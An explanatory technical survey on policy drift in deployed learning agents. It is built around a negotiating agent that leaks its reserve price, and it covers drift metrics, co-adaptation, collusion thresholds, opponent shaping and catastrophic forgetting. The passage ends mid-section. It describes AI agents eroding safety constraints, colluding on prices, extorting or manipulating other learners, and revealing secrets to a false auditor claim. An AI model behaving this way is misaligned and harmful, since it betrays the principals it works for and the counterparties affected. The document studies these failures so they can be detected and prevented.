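# Drift in deployed learned agents through adaptation to other agents and forgetting of earlier training

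## What drifts in a deployed agent, and how drift is defined

A learned agent is a program that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired in training rather than one a programmer wrote. Developers test an agent before they release it, and the results describe the agent as it was when tested. Many agents stay fixed after release, but others continue learning from their users or the notes they keep, and their behaviour can move away from what the developers approved. Policy drift is a change after release in what an agent does in the same situations. It can happen because other agents adapt to the agent and so change what it learns, or because further learning erases or overrides earlier training, including safety constraints.

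Suppose a company buys its supplies through a software agent that bargains over price by exchanging messages with sellers' software agents. Before each negotiation, the company gives its agent a reserve price, the most the company will pay, say $100 a unit. The company has trained the agent never to reveal that figure, because a seller who knows the buyer will pay $100 has little reason to accept $80.

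Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from scores on its own actions. The situation, or state, is the information the agent has when it acts, such as the product, the reserve price and the messages so far. An action is its next message. The policy, written π, is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. The reward is a number that scores the result, such as the dollars saved below the reserve price. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. In the standard formula, also used in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) defines deployment as putting a trained policy into its intended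 operating environment, where it makes decisions with real effects.

That reward does not account for secrecy, so the agent also needs a constraint, a learned limit on behaviour. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal version, which combines a cost function separate from the reward with a requirement that the expected total cost stay at or below a fixed limit. The purchasing agent might incur a cost of 1 for each message that reveals the reserve price and 0 for any other. The paper treats the limit as soft, meaning that it has to hold on average. An agent trained this way may therefore still reveal the price on rare occasions, even though the company instructed it never to do so.

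A learning rule is the procedure that turns experience into a new policy. According to Behdin and colleagues, most deployed reinforcement-learning systems stop learning at release and resume only when performance has degraded enough to force retraining, a practice they want to end.

### Weights, memory and context

An agent can change after release in three places: its weights, its persistent memory and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the neural network, and fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, changes them. If the company fine-tunes its agent every month on that month's best deals, the weights retain whatever those deals have in common. The persistent memory is a store outside the network, often a collection of text notes, that the agent writes to after one negotiation and searches before the next. The context is the text the network is currently processing,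 which includes its instructions, any retrieved notes and the conversation so far. If a seller's agent wears down the buyer's agent over forty messages, only the context of the buyer's agent changes, and the effect ends with the session unless that agent writes a note about it.

Researchers disagree about which of these changes count as changes in the learned policy. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, count only durable changes in the weights or another trained component, which remain when the agent is without access to its notes. An agent that only reads and writes notes keeps the same weights across sessions, so without its notes it would bargain exactly as it did at release.

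*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent built on the opposite view. Its language model never changes, but its policy has the memory M as one of its inputs:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

The sum runs over the entries c in memory, where μ is the probability of retrieving an entry and p is the probability that the fixed model takes action a after reading it. In an invented example, the purchasing agent has one note in memory, "be polite and patient", and reveals its reserve price 1% of the time when a seller asks. It then adds a second note, "deals close faster when the seller knows our ceiling". It retrieves this note in one negotiation out of ten, and when it does, it reveals the price half the time. The overall rate rises almost sixfold, to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%, without any change to the model's weights.

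Other work takes the same view as *Memento-Skills*. *Learning on the Job* (2026) treats memory as the trainable state of an agent with frozen weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) goes further and counts the model, memory, tools and workflow together as the policy's parameters, because a self-evolving agent (one that updates these parts from its own experience) can change any of them.

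Everyone in this dispute seems to agree about what the systems do. They differ in what they hold fixed, and Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* why that is hard to avoid. They define an agent as a function from its whole history of actions and observations to probabilities over its next action. By this definition, a frozen network with a growing notebook is one unchanging function, because everything in the notebook came from the history. Describing the agent as learning requires picking a set of simpler agents, called a basis, and treating the agent as switching among them. The paper proves that every agent has infinitely many such bases, and that the same agent can be a continual learner relative to one basis but not another. The note-keeping agent has stopped learning if the basis is the set of possible weight settings, but it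 is still learning if the basis is the set of possible combinations of weights and notes. Abel and colleagues conjecture that any definition of learning will depend on an arbitrary choice like this, though they add that practical limits narrow it considerably.

A workable definition of policy drift measures change from what the company approved, which was the agent's weights together with any notes in its memory. The situation is whatever then arrives from outside, such as the product, the reserve price and the seller's messages. By this convention, a change to the weights or the notes is a change in policy, and the conversation in the context is part of the situation. The convention counts notes as policy because a note that survives into the next negotiation affects sellers who had no part in writing it, just as new weights would.

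It still matters whether the notes or the weights have changed. An operator can read a note and delete it, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that weights can't be audited or reversed in the same way. A change in weights may also affect more of the agent's behavior. Xu and colleagues consider a frozen model that remains unreliable at combining familiar concepts in new ways, even when shown examples. They prove that its store of notes has to cover most of the combinations one by one, while a suitable learner that updates its weights can learn the general rule from far fewer examples. This advantage disappears when the frozen model can combine the concepts well from a few examples. By the same reasoning, a bad lesson stored in the weights could affect negotiations quite unlike the ones in which the agent learned it.

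### Drift as a number

The reference policy, written π₀ below, is the version that the company tested and approved. Policy drift is the average divergence between the current policy and the reference policy over a fixed set of n situations:

D = (1/n) Σ KL( π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s) )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum over all actions of p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a)). It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Schulman and colleagues use an average of this divergence during training to cap how far a single update may move the policy.

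Suppose a seller asks, "What is the most you could pay?", and the agent can do one of two things, decline or reveal. The reference policy declines with probability 0.99 and reveals with probability 0.01. After some months of learning the current policy declines with probability 0.80 and reveals with probability 0.20. The divergence in this situation is

0.20 · ln(0.20/0.01) + 0.80 · ln(0.80/0.99) ≈ 0.599 − 0.170 = 0.429

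The order of the two policies affects the result. With the reference first, the same change comes to about 0.181, so a drift figure means little unless the order is stated. If the reference policy gave revealing a probability of exactly 0, any chance of revealing under the other policy would make the first figure infinite. Total variation, which Schulman and colleagues also use, avoids this problem. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here 0.19, and never exceeds 1.

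A more serious difficulty is that averaging can hide a large change in a single situation. Suppose an agent is checked in 100 situations and has changed only in the one where the seller asks for the ceiling. Its average drift is 0.429/100, or about 0.004. Suppose a second agent still withholds its reserve price but has shifted, in all 100 situations, from an even split between two greetings to a 60–40 split. Its average drift is about 0.020, nearly five times as large, although the change would not matter to the company. Ranking the agents by their largest divergence in any single situation reverses the order, with 0.429 for the first and 0.020 for the second. Schulman and colleagues started with this maximum because their theory required it, then switched to the average because a separate limit for every state was impractical. Someone checking a finished agent on a few hundred situations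 can compute both.

The formula does not cover every use of "drift". In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), drift occurs within a single task and starts at the step where the agent's actions stop matching any faithful way of completing it. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) study context drift, the loss of the user's goal over a long conversation, with the model's weights fixed. At every turn they compute the KL divergence between the tested model and a reference model, GPT-4.1. They find that it levels off and that reminders of the goal usually lower it. But two different models diverge from the first message, so the gap between them could be steady even if the tested model did not change.

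### Changes that look like drift

An environment is non-stationary when its responses to the same action change over time. Behdin and colleagues list four sources of non-stationarity after deployment, and the purchasing agent could face all of them. Its own bargaining changes how sellers treat it next time. Steel prices move for reasons unrelated to the agent. The company may start to prefer quick delivery over a low price. And some seller will try a tactic that did not appear in training. A frozen policy can do worse under any of these changes. If sellers' agents learn that the buyer always concedes on the fifth message, the company's savings fall, but D stays at zero because the agent still acts the same way in the same situation.

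When the purchasing agent is also learning, each agent is part of the other's changing environment. For this reason, *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) lists non-stationarity as a standing problem for agents that learn independently. When each agent changes in response to the other's changes, the process is called co-adaptation, and it can produce policy drift in both.

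Replacing an agent's model can also look like drift. Many companies rent the language model inside their agent, and Behdin and colleagues observe that most providers release a new one every few months. D may jump on the day of the switch, but the formula cannot distinguish a change of model from something the agent learned. Telling them apart requires a record of which model was running on which date.

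The third thing that can be mistaken for drift is an old fault that nobody tested for. For example, the purchasing agent may always have revealed its reserve price to anyone claiming to be the company's auditor, but no seller tried this until a year after release. The agent then seems to the company to have changed. The company can check by keeping a copy of the reference policy, with its original notes, and sending it the same message. If the copy also reveals the price, testing missed the fault and the agent has not drifted.

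### Harmful drift and wanted adaptation

A company that lets its agent keep learning wants it to change. If the agent finds that steel sellers discount heavily at the end of a quarter and learns to wait, D goes up and the company saves money. D would also go up if the agent learned to give away its reserve price, because the formula doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses the agent's assigned objective to separate task refinement from drift. A coding agent fixing a login bug refines its task if it also updates a related security library, but drifts if it moves on to tuning unrelated database queries. This test works when someone has written the objective down precisely enough. It would not identify drift in the purchasing agent, whose objective is still to buy cheaply even while it leaks.

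A list of forbidden actions is not enough by itself either. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) gives a short proof. If two records of an agent's behaviour, one from its admission to service and one from later, contain no forbidden actions, then every mixture of the two is also free of them. Yet the mixture's distance from the original behaviour can be anything from zero to the full distance between the two records. The purchasing agent could go from firm refusals to remarks such as "we might stretch to three figures" without stating its reserve price, and a filter that searches for that price would find nothing.

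The distinction therefore requires a reference policy, to show that behaviour has changed, and a constraint, to show that the company forbids the change. Both must be stated in advance. Suppose the company tolerates up to a 2% chance that the agent reveals the price when a seller asks. The chance was 1% under the reference policy and is 20% under the current one, so the agent's drift is harmful. If the company had tolerated no chance at all, the reference policy would also have violated the constraint, and the company would have approved a faulty agent that later got worse.

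### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

An agent can drift harmfully without anyone teaching it to leak, simply by losing the habit of refusing. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier learned behaviour caused by training on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported in 1989 that a small neural network which had learned the sums involving one lost them when they trained it on the sums involving two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts that they found the same abrupt loss when they imitated a classic experiment on human memory, and that Roger Ratcliff then found it in networks of various types and sizes. French credits both their paper and Ratcliff's with bringing the problem to the field's attention. The problem persists in today's deep networks, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes as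 almost completely lacking the human ability to learn one thing after another.

Training must trade off stability, a network's ability to retain what it has learned, against plasticity, its ability to learn something new. Freezing the weights gives complete stability and no plasticity. Fine-tuning the purchasing agent without restriction on last month's deals gives plenty of plasticity, but if no seller in those deals asked for the ceiling, nothing in the new data trains the agent to keep refusing. Coursey and colleagues require the current policy's expected reward on every earlier task to be within a tolerance ε of that achieved by the best policy found when the agent trained on that task. The policy must also meet the cost limits on both the earlier tasks and the present one.

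In that condition, forgetting is a loss of performance, while D measures a change in behaviour, and the two need not occur together. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its original, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much the model had forgotten of other tasks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. The correlation across its models, training methods and datasets was 0.52, which would leave nearly three quarters of the variation in forgetting unexplained, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. A drift figure is therefore a reason to retest the agent's old skills and constraints, but it is a poor substitute for those tests.

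Evidence about drift comes from mathematical models, controlled experiments, observation of deployed systems and tests of remedies. Researchers can use a model to prove that certain assumptions about how agents learn lead to drift, but not that real agents satisfy those assumptions. In an experiment, the researcher has both the reference policy and the current one and can test them in the same situations, but usually only for a short time and in a simulated market or on a benchmark. Outsiders who observe a deployed system seldom have the reference policy, so they have difficulty ruling out other changes that look like drift. Tests of remedies show whether a method reduced drift in the setting where it was tried. Some published work fits none of these descriptions. *Agent Drift* (2026) sorts drift among language-model agents into semantic, coordination and behavioural patterns, but the 342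 cases behind its categories are theoretical projections, so they are hypotheses about deployed agents, not observations.

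## Mathematical models of agents that adapt to one another

When a purchasing agent bargains with a seller's agent, the result depends on what both of them do. The usual model of this is a stochastic game, in which the next state and each agent's reward depend on the actions of all the agents together. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use it to study agents that learn at the same time. Let a be the buyer's action, b the seller's action and π₂ the seller's policy. The game has fixed rules: P(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability of each next state s′, and r(s, a, b) gives the buyer's reward. But the buyer controls only a, so what it experiences is an average over whatever the seller might do:

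P₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ π₂(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

r₁(s, a) = Σ π₂(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

Both sums run over the seller's actions b. When the seller learns, π₂ changes, so P₁ and r₁ change even though P and r stay the same. The buyer's environment is therefore non-stationary.

Suppose the seller announces that its offer expires today. The deadline is either genuine or a bluff, and the buyer either accepts or waits. The buyer scores +1 for waiting out a bluff or accepting before a genuine deadline, and −1 otherwise. If the seller bluffs 80% of the time, waiting scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If the seller later bluffs only 30% of the time, the average falls to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, even though the message and the buyer's reply are the same.

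If the seller's policy in a given situation shifts by a total variation distance of δ, the average reward for any one of the buyer's actions there can change by at most δ times the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. In the example, the shift is 0.5 and the gap is 2, so the limit is 1, which is exactly how far the reward moved. Small changes in one partner's policy therefore have small immediate effects on reward, but the changes can add up when both sides keep responding to each other.

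The derivation assumes only that the seller's policy changes in ways the buyer can't see. The seller doesn't have to be clever or hostile. If the buyer could read the seller's weights and knew its learning rule, it could count the weights as part of the state, and the environment would be stationary again. But companies that bargain with each other have little reason to share that information.

### Two learners that circle each other

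The deadline example has the same structure as matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Assume the seller's score is always the negative of the buyer's. Let x be the buyer's probability of waiting minus ½, and y the seller's probability of bluffing minus ½. The buyer's expected score is then 4xy and the seller's is −4xy. The only equilibrium (a pair of policies that neither side can improve on alone) is x = y = 0, where each side chooses each of its two actions with probability ½.

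Suppose both agents learn by gradient steps, which means that each moves its probability in the direction that would raise its own score if the other stood still. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) gives the update rule, which for a step size of 0.05 is

x′ = x + 0.2y,  y′ = y − 0.2x

The 0.2 is the step size multiplied by the 4 in the score. Squaring and adding the two equations gives x′² + y′² = 1.04(x² + y²), so each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.04, an increase of about 2%. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves the same growth formula for a general step size.

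Each step also turns the pair of policies about 11.3 degrees around the equilibrium, so a full circle takes about 32 steps. If the policies start at a distance of 0.1 from the equilibrium, they reach a distance of 0.5 after ln 5 / ln √1.04 ≈ 82 steps. The nearest points of the boundary, where one of the agents always takes the same action, are 0.5 from the equilibrium. The exact step at which the policies reach the boundary depends on their position in the circle. If the buyer starts by waiting 60% of the time and the seller by bluffing 50% of the time, an update first crosses the boundary at step 86. If the agents then reset any probability below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, as in the 2011 paper, they continue to cycle and reach each side of the boundary in turn.

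Each agent is correctly following its own gradient, so neither is malfunctioning. The buyer's policy passes through 50–50 twice in every circle. If the company approved a 50–50 policy and compared the buyer's policy with it at one of those moments, it would measure no drift.

The outcome depends on the learning rule. If the agents take turns, so that the seller responds to the buyer's new policy instead of its old one, the growth stops. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that turn-taking keeps a quantity constant, which here is x² + y² + 0.2xy. A buyer and seller who start at the point above then circle forever at a distance between about 0.095 and 0.105. In continuous time, with infinitely small steps, the distance stays constant.

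Bailey and Piliouras had earlier proved that, for a wide family of learning rules, agents that learn simultaneously move away from equilibrium even if their step sizes shrink or differ. According to *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019), unequal learning rates in matching pennies stretch the circle along the faster agent's axis but don't move the equilibrium.

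Some update rules, such as extrapolation, converge. In extrapolation, each agent computes where a normal step would take both agents, then moves from its original position using the gradient at that predicted point. By the formula of Gidel and colleagues, each step in this example multiplies the squared distance by 1 − 0.04 + 0.0016 = 0.9616, so the distance shrinks by about 1.9% per step and halves in about 35 steps.

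These calculations assume two agents with exactly opposed interests who know each other's current probabilities. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) states this full-information assumption and notes that agents who see only each other's moves would have to estimate the gradient. Deployed agents see only moves, update on different schedules, and usually deal with many partners whose interests partly overlap with theirs. According to Hu and colleagues, many multi-agent methods make assumptions that real systems often don't meet, including synchronous updating and a fixed set of agents. So the 82 steps are not a forecast for a real market. The model does show that two sound learning rules can produce endless drift without any outside disturbance, and that a detail such as who updates first can determine whether the drift grows.

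### Improvement that goes in a circle

An agent that adapts to its current partners may or may not improve overall, depending on the game. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a game by a function φ(v, w), which is positive when agent v beats agent w, negative when v loses and zero when they tie. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

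Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every two-player symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f such that φ(v, w), the result of v against w, equals f(v) − f(w). An agent that beats the latest opponent then has a higher rating than that opponent and also beats every agent that opponent beats. In a cyclic game, each agent's results against all opponents average out to zero, so any gain against some opponents comes with an equal loss against others.

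Their simplest cyclic example is the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, v = (v₁, v₂), and the result of a match is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

Geometrically, v beats w if the shorter way round from w to v is clockwise. The best reply to any opponent is a point on the rim a quarter turn clockwise from it. If the disc has radius 1 and the learner starts as agent A at three o'clock, (1, 0), the best reply is B at six o'clock, (0, −1), which wins by 1. The best reply to B is C at nine o'clock, and the best reply to C is D at twelve o'clock. Each new agent beats its predecessor by the largest possible margin, but C only ties with A, and D loses to A by 1. The best reply to D is A, so after four rounds of improvement the learner is back where it started.

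Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, can cycle in this way if each version trains only against the last one. Some real progress between versions doesn't necessarily prevent this. If each new version also gains 0.2 in a transitive rating, D beats C by 1.2 but still loses to A by 0.4, because its rating advantage of 0.6 over A is smaller than the cyclic loss of 1.

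Something similar could happen to the purchasing agent. It learns to wait because sellers bluff about deadlines. Sellers respond by setting genuine deadlines, so it learns to accept quickly, which makes it vulnerable to the bluffs it used to resist. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because a buyer and a seller have different roles and their interests aren't fully opposed. But testing is difficult for the same reason, since a high score against this month's sellers is not evidence that the agent can still handle last year's. Adding a few more opponents to the test would not resolve this because, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, an agent that looks worse than another may be part of a cycle whose other members nobody has observed.

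### Tipping into collusion

In the models so far, behaviour changes gradually, but it can also change abruptly when an action benefits an agent only if enough others take it. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with eight agents to test whether language models pick up collusion from one another. The eight could be sellers' agents, trained not to collude, that each decide every round whether to join in keeping prices high. Joining multiplies an agent's capital by 1.2 if at least four agents join, and by 0.8 otherwise. Abstaining leaves its capital unchanged.

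Suppose an agent expects each of the other seven to join with probability p, independently. If it joins, it needs at least three of them, so its chance of success is

S = 1 − (1−p)⁷ − 7p(1−p)⁶ − 21p²(1−p)⁵

The expected multiplier from joining is 0.8 + 0.4S, which exceeds 1 when S is more than one half, or when p is above about 0.36. Joining multiplies capital by 0.987 on average at p = 0.35 and by 1.032 at p = 0.40. A change of five percentage points in what the others do is therefore enough to make collusion profitable on average. Once it is profitable, more agents join, p rises and the expected multiplier increases further. Below the threshold, the feedback reverses and collusion dies out.

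If all eight are needed, S is p⁷ and the threshold rises to about 0.91. But expected payoff may be the wrong target when capital is multiplied every round. A success followed by a failure gives 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so an agent that succeeds half the time slowly loses its capital, even though its expected multiplier is 1. An agent that maximises long-run growth maximises the average logarithm of the multiplier, so it joins only if S is above about 0.55.

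| Agents needed | Joining pays on expected payoff if p exceeds | Joining pays on long-run growth if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The number of agents needed for collusion matters much more than the choice between the two goals. An operator would gain far more by making collusion harder to complete than by making the agents more cautious about risk.

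The model's weakest assumption is probably that agents decide independently. Many deployed agents run on the same few language models, and copies of one model that read the same history will tend to decide alike. If the other seven always acted as a block, S would equal p, and the expected-payoff threshold would be 0.5 whether collusion needed two agents or all eight. Correlation would therefore make collusion much easier when all eight are needed, but harder when only two are. The model also assumes that agents know p, that they care only about capital and that nobody punishes collusion. The payoffs leave out the reluctance added by training against collusion, so the calculation can't show how much reward would overcome it.

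### Steering what a partner learns

The agents described so far react to one another without trying to influence how the others learn. Trying to do so is called opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), and contrast it with a naive learner, which treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ is the learning step it expects its partner to take next. To a first approximation its update is

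Δθ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here δ is agent 1's step size, η is its partner's, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is ordinary learning. The second term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in its partner's parameters by how much agent 1 can alter the direction of its partner's learning.

In the deadline game with both step sizes at 0.05, the buyer's extra term is −0.04x, a small pull back towards 50–50. If both agents use LOLA, their updates are identical to those of extrapolation, and the distance from equilibrium shrinks by 1.9% a step. If only the buyer uses it, the pair circles the equilibrium without moving further from it, because the buyer is in effect replying to a move the seller is about to make. Foerster and colleagues found a similar contrast in repeated matching pennies. With exact gradients, LOLA agents ended at the equilibrium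 in 98.8% of cases, while naive learners never did.

Shaping can cause drift as well as remove it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the repeated version that Foerster and colleagues used, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, both did better than this, but the LOLA agent, which was steering its partner, gained more, averaging −1.28 to its partner's −1.54.

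A LOLA agent has to know its partner's payoffs, learning rule and parameters, though it can estimate the parameters less reliably from observed behaviour. It also looks only one learning step ahead. LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which *COLA* (2022) notes is false whenever the partner is using LOLA too. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that LOLA can push agents away from points where ordinary learning would have settled.

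Later methods need less. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reduces shaping to a change in the advantage, a number that measures how much better an action turned out than the agent's average in that situation. For two agents the modified advantage, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives it, is

A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)] · A₂(t)

The sum runs over all earlier steps k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. If the interaction has gone better than expected for agent 1, the bracket is positive, and agent 1 learns to favour actions that help its partner. If it has gone worse, agent 1 learns to favour actions that hurt its partner. The resulting behaviour resembles tit-for-tat, but the method still requires an estimate of the partner's advantage.

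A different approach treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a learning rule in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Once deployed, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaping agent and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the shaping agent in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with the shaping agent fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on the sequence of policies, and testing only the final policy would not have shown how it worked. Each rule was trained for a particular game, and in a more complex grid game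 the learned rule did no shaping.

Shaping also works between language models, at least small ones. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on a model with about two billion parameters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended in mutual defection and scored 1.00 each. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper scored 3.96 and its partner 0.10. But in the stag hunt, where both players do best if they trust each other to cooperate, a shaper raised both scores from 1.30 to 3.96.

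These numbers probably overstate what one seller could do to a deployed purchasing agent. In the experiment, the partner updated its weights after every 20-round episode and trained only on games with the shaper. If a company fine-tunes its agent monthly on deals with hundreds of sellers, each seller has less influence, unless many of them use the same tactic. The experiment restricted the agents to single-word moves in two-action games, and Garcia Segura and colleagues acknowledge that free conversation could strengthen or weaken the effect.

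An agent that adapts to its opponents within a game can be exploited even when its weights are frozen. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against a wide range of fixed strategies until it could identify an opponent and adapt to it within a single game of 100 rounds. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting its tendency to adapt to make it cooperate on unfair terms. When two such extorters trained against each other, they pushed each other into cooperation, so the outcome depends on whether the partner can influence the extorter in return.

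In the frozen agent, only the context changed, so its policy would drift only if it also kept notes. But dilution does not protect it during the game, because everything in its context comes from its one current partner.

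## Mathematical models of forgetting

An agent that updates its weights can lose a constraint even if no other agent adapts to it. A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that improves its output on one task usually alters its output on others.

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. Let L_A be the loss on an old task and L_B the loss on a new one. Their gradients, g_A and g_B, point in the directions that raise each loss fastest. A training step on the new task moves the weights by −ηg_B, where η is a small step size. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the first-order effect on the old task, which for this step is

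ΔL_A ≈ −η g_A · g_B

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the step lowers both losses. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls this transfer. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative and the old loss rises, which the paper calls interference. The formula is symmetric, so in this second case a step of the same size on the old task would raise the new loss just as much. Performance on the old task gets worse only because training on it has stopped.

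### A network with two weights

In a simple example, a network with two weights turns an input (x₁, x₂) into the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where an output of 1 means a firm refusal. In the constraint task, a seller asks for the purchasing agent's reserve price, which the agent should refuse to give, so the input (1, 0) has target 1. In the new task, a seller asks for a delivery date, which the agent should give, so the input (0.8, 0.6) has target 0. The loss on each task is half the squared error.

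The weights start at (1, 0), which satisfies the constraint exactly but gives an output of 0.8 on the new task. The old loss is at its minimum, so g_A is zero and the first-order formula predicts no forgetting. A step of size 0.1 on the new task moves the weights to (0.936, −0.048), where g_A is (−0.064, 0), g_B is (0.576, 0.432) and their dot product is about −0.037. Interference therefore begins with the second step, and a developer who compared the gradients at release would have missed it.

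Training on the new task alone leaves the weights at (0.36, −0.48). The output for the delivery question is now 0, as intended, but the output for the reserve price has fallen from 1 to 0.36. None of the new data concerned the reserve price, but that constraint weakened because both questions use the first weight.

The agent could have learned the new task without forgetting the earlier one. Training on both tasks together finds the weights (1, −1.33), which satisfy both exactly. Training on the new task alone finds a different solution because it is closer to the starting weights, at a distance of 0.8 rather than 1.33. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses linear models like this one, which have more weights than each task needs. In such a model, gradient descent run to convergence ends at the solution of the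 current task nearest to its starting point.

Retraining on the constraint task repairs the damage gradually. If the company alternates between the two tasks and trains each to convergence, the refusal falls short of 1 by 0.64 after the first round, 0.41 after the second and 0.26 after the third. The shortfall drops below 0.05 only after the seventh round. Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting always shrinks toward zero under such a repeating schedule, provided that one set of weights fits all the tasks. They also construct long sequences of tasks, each seen only once, after which the agent has forgotten almost everything, even though one set of weights would have fitted them all.

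A more direct fix is to remove the part of each training step that would change the old output. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) does this by keeping weight changes perpendicular to old inputs, which leaves the layer's outputs for those inputs unchanged. In the example, only w₂ can then change, and training on the new task moves the weights straight to (1, −1.33). But the method protects only inputs whose directions have been stored.

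### Deriving elastic weight consolidation

Since the first-order term vanishes at the old minimum, the second-order term gives a better estimate of the damage. Let θ* be the weights after the old task and Δ = θ − θ* the change since then. Expanding the old loss gives

L_A(θ) ≈ L_A(θ*) + g_A · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_A at θ*. With g_A equal to zero, the estimated rise in the old loss is ½ΔᵀHΔ. Adding this to the new loss would approximate training on both tasks, without the old data.

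H is far too large to store for a modern network, since a billion weights would give it 10¹⁸ entries. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, replaced it with the diagonal of a related matrix, the Fisher information, which has one entry per weight. The result is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a penalty on changing the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks:

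L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The sum runs over the weights, and λ sets the importance of the old task. Fᵢ is the squared derivative of the log-probability of an output with respect to weight i, averaged over old inputs and the network's own outputs. The Fisher matrix approximates H near a minimum. It is never negative and requires only first derivatives.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the same penalty from Bayes' rule. They represent what the network learned from the old data as a probability distribution over weights, which becomes the prior for the new task. They approximate this distribution by a Gaussian centred on θ*, which is narrow for weights that the old data determined precisely.

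In the two-weight example, if the network's output is the mean of a bell curve with variance 1, the Fisher matrix has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is then (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)², which holds the first weight in place and leaves the second free to change. Training ends at (1, −1.33) for any positive λ. A penalty that treats both weights alike does worse. With λ = 1, training ends at (0.68, −0.24), where the refusal has dropped to 0.68 and the output on the new task is still 0.4.

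### Where the diagonal approximation fails

EWC works perfectly here because the constraint depends on a single weight. Suppose we rotate both inputs and the starting weights by 45 degrees. The constraint input becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the starting outputs stay the same. But all four entries of the Fisher matrix are now ½, because the constraint depends only on the sum of the two weights. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount would not change the constraint's output.

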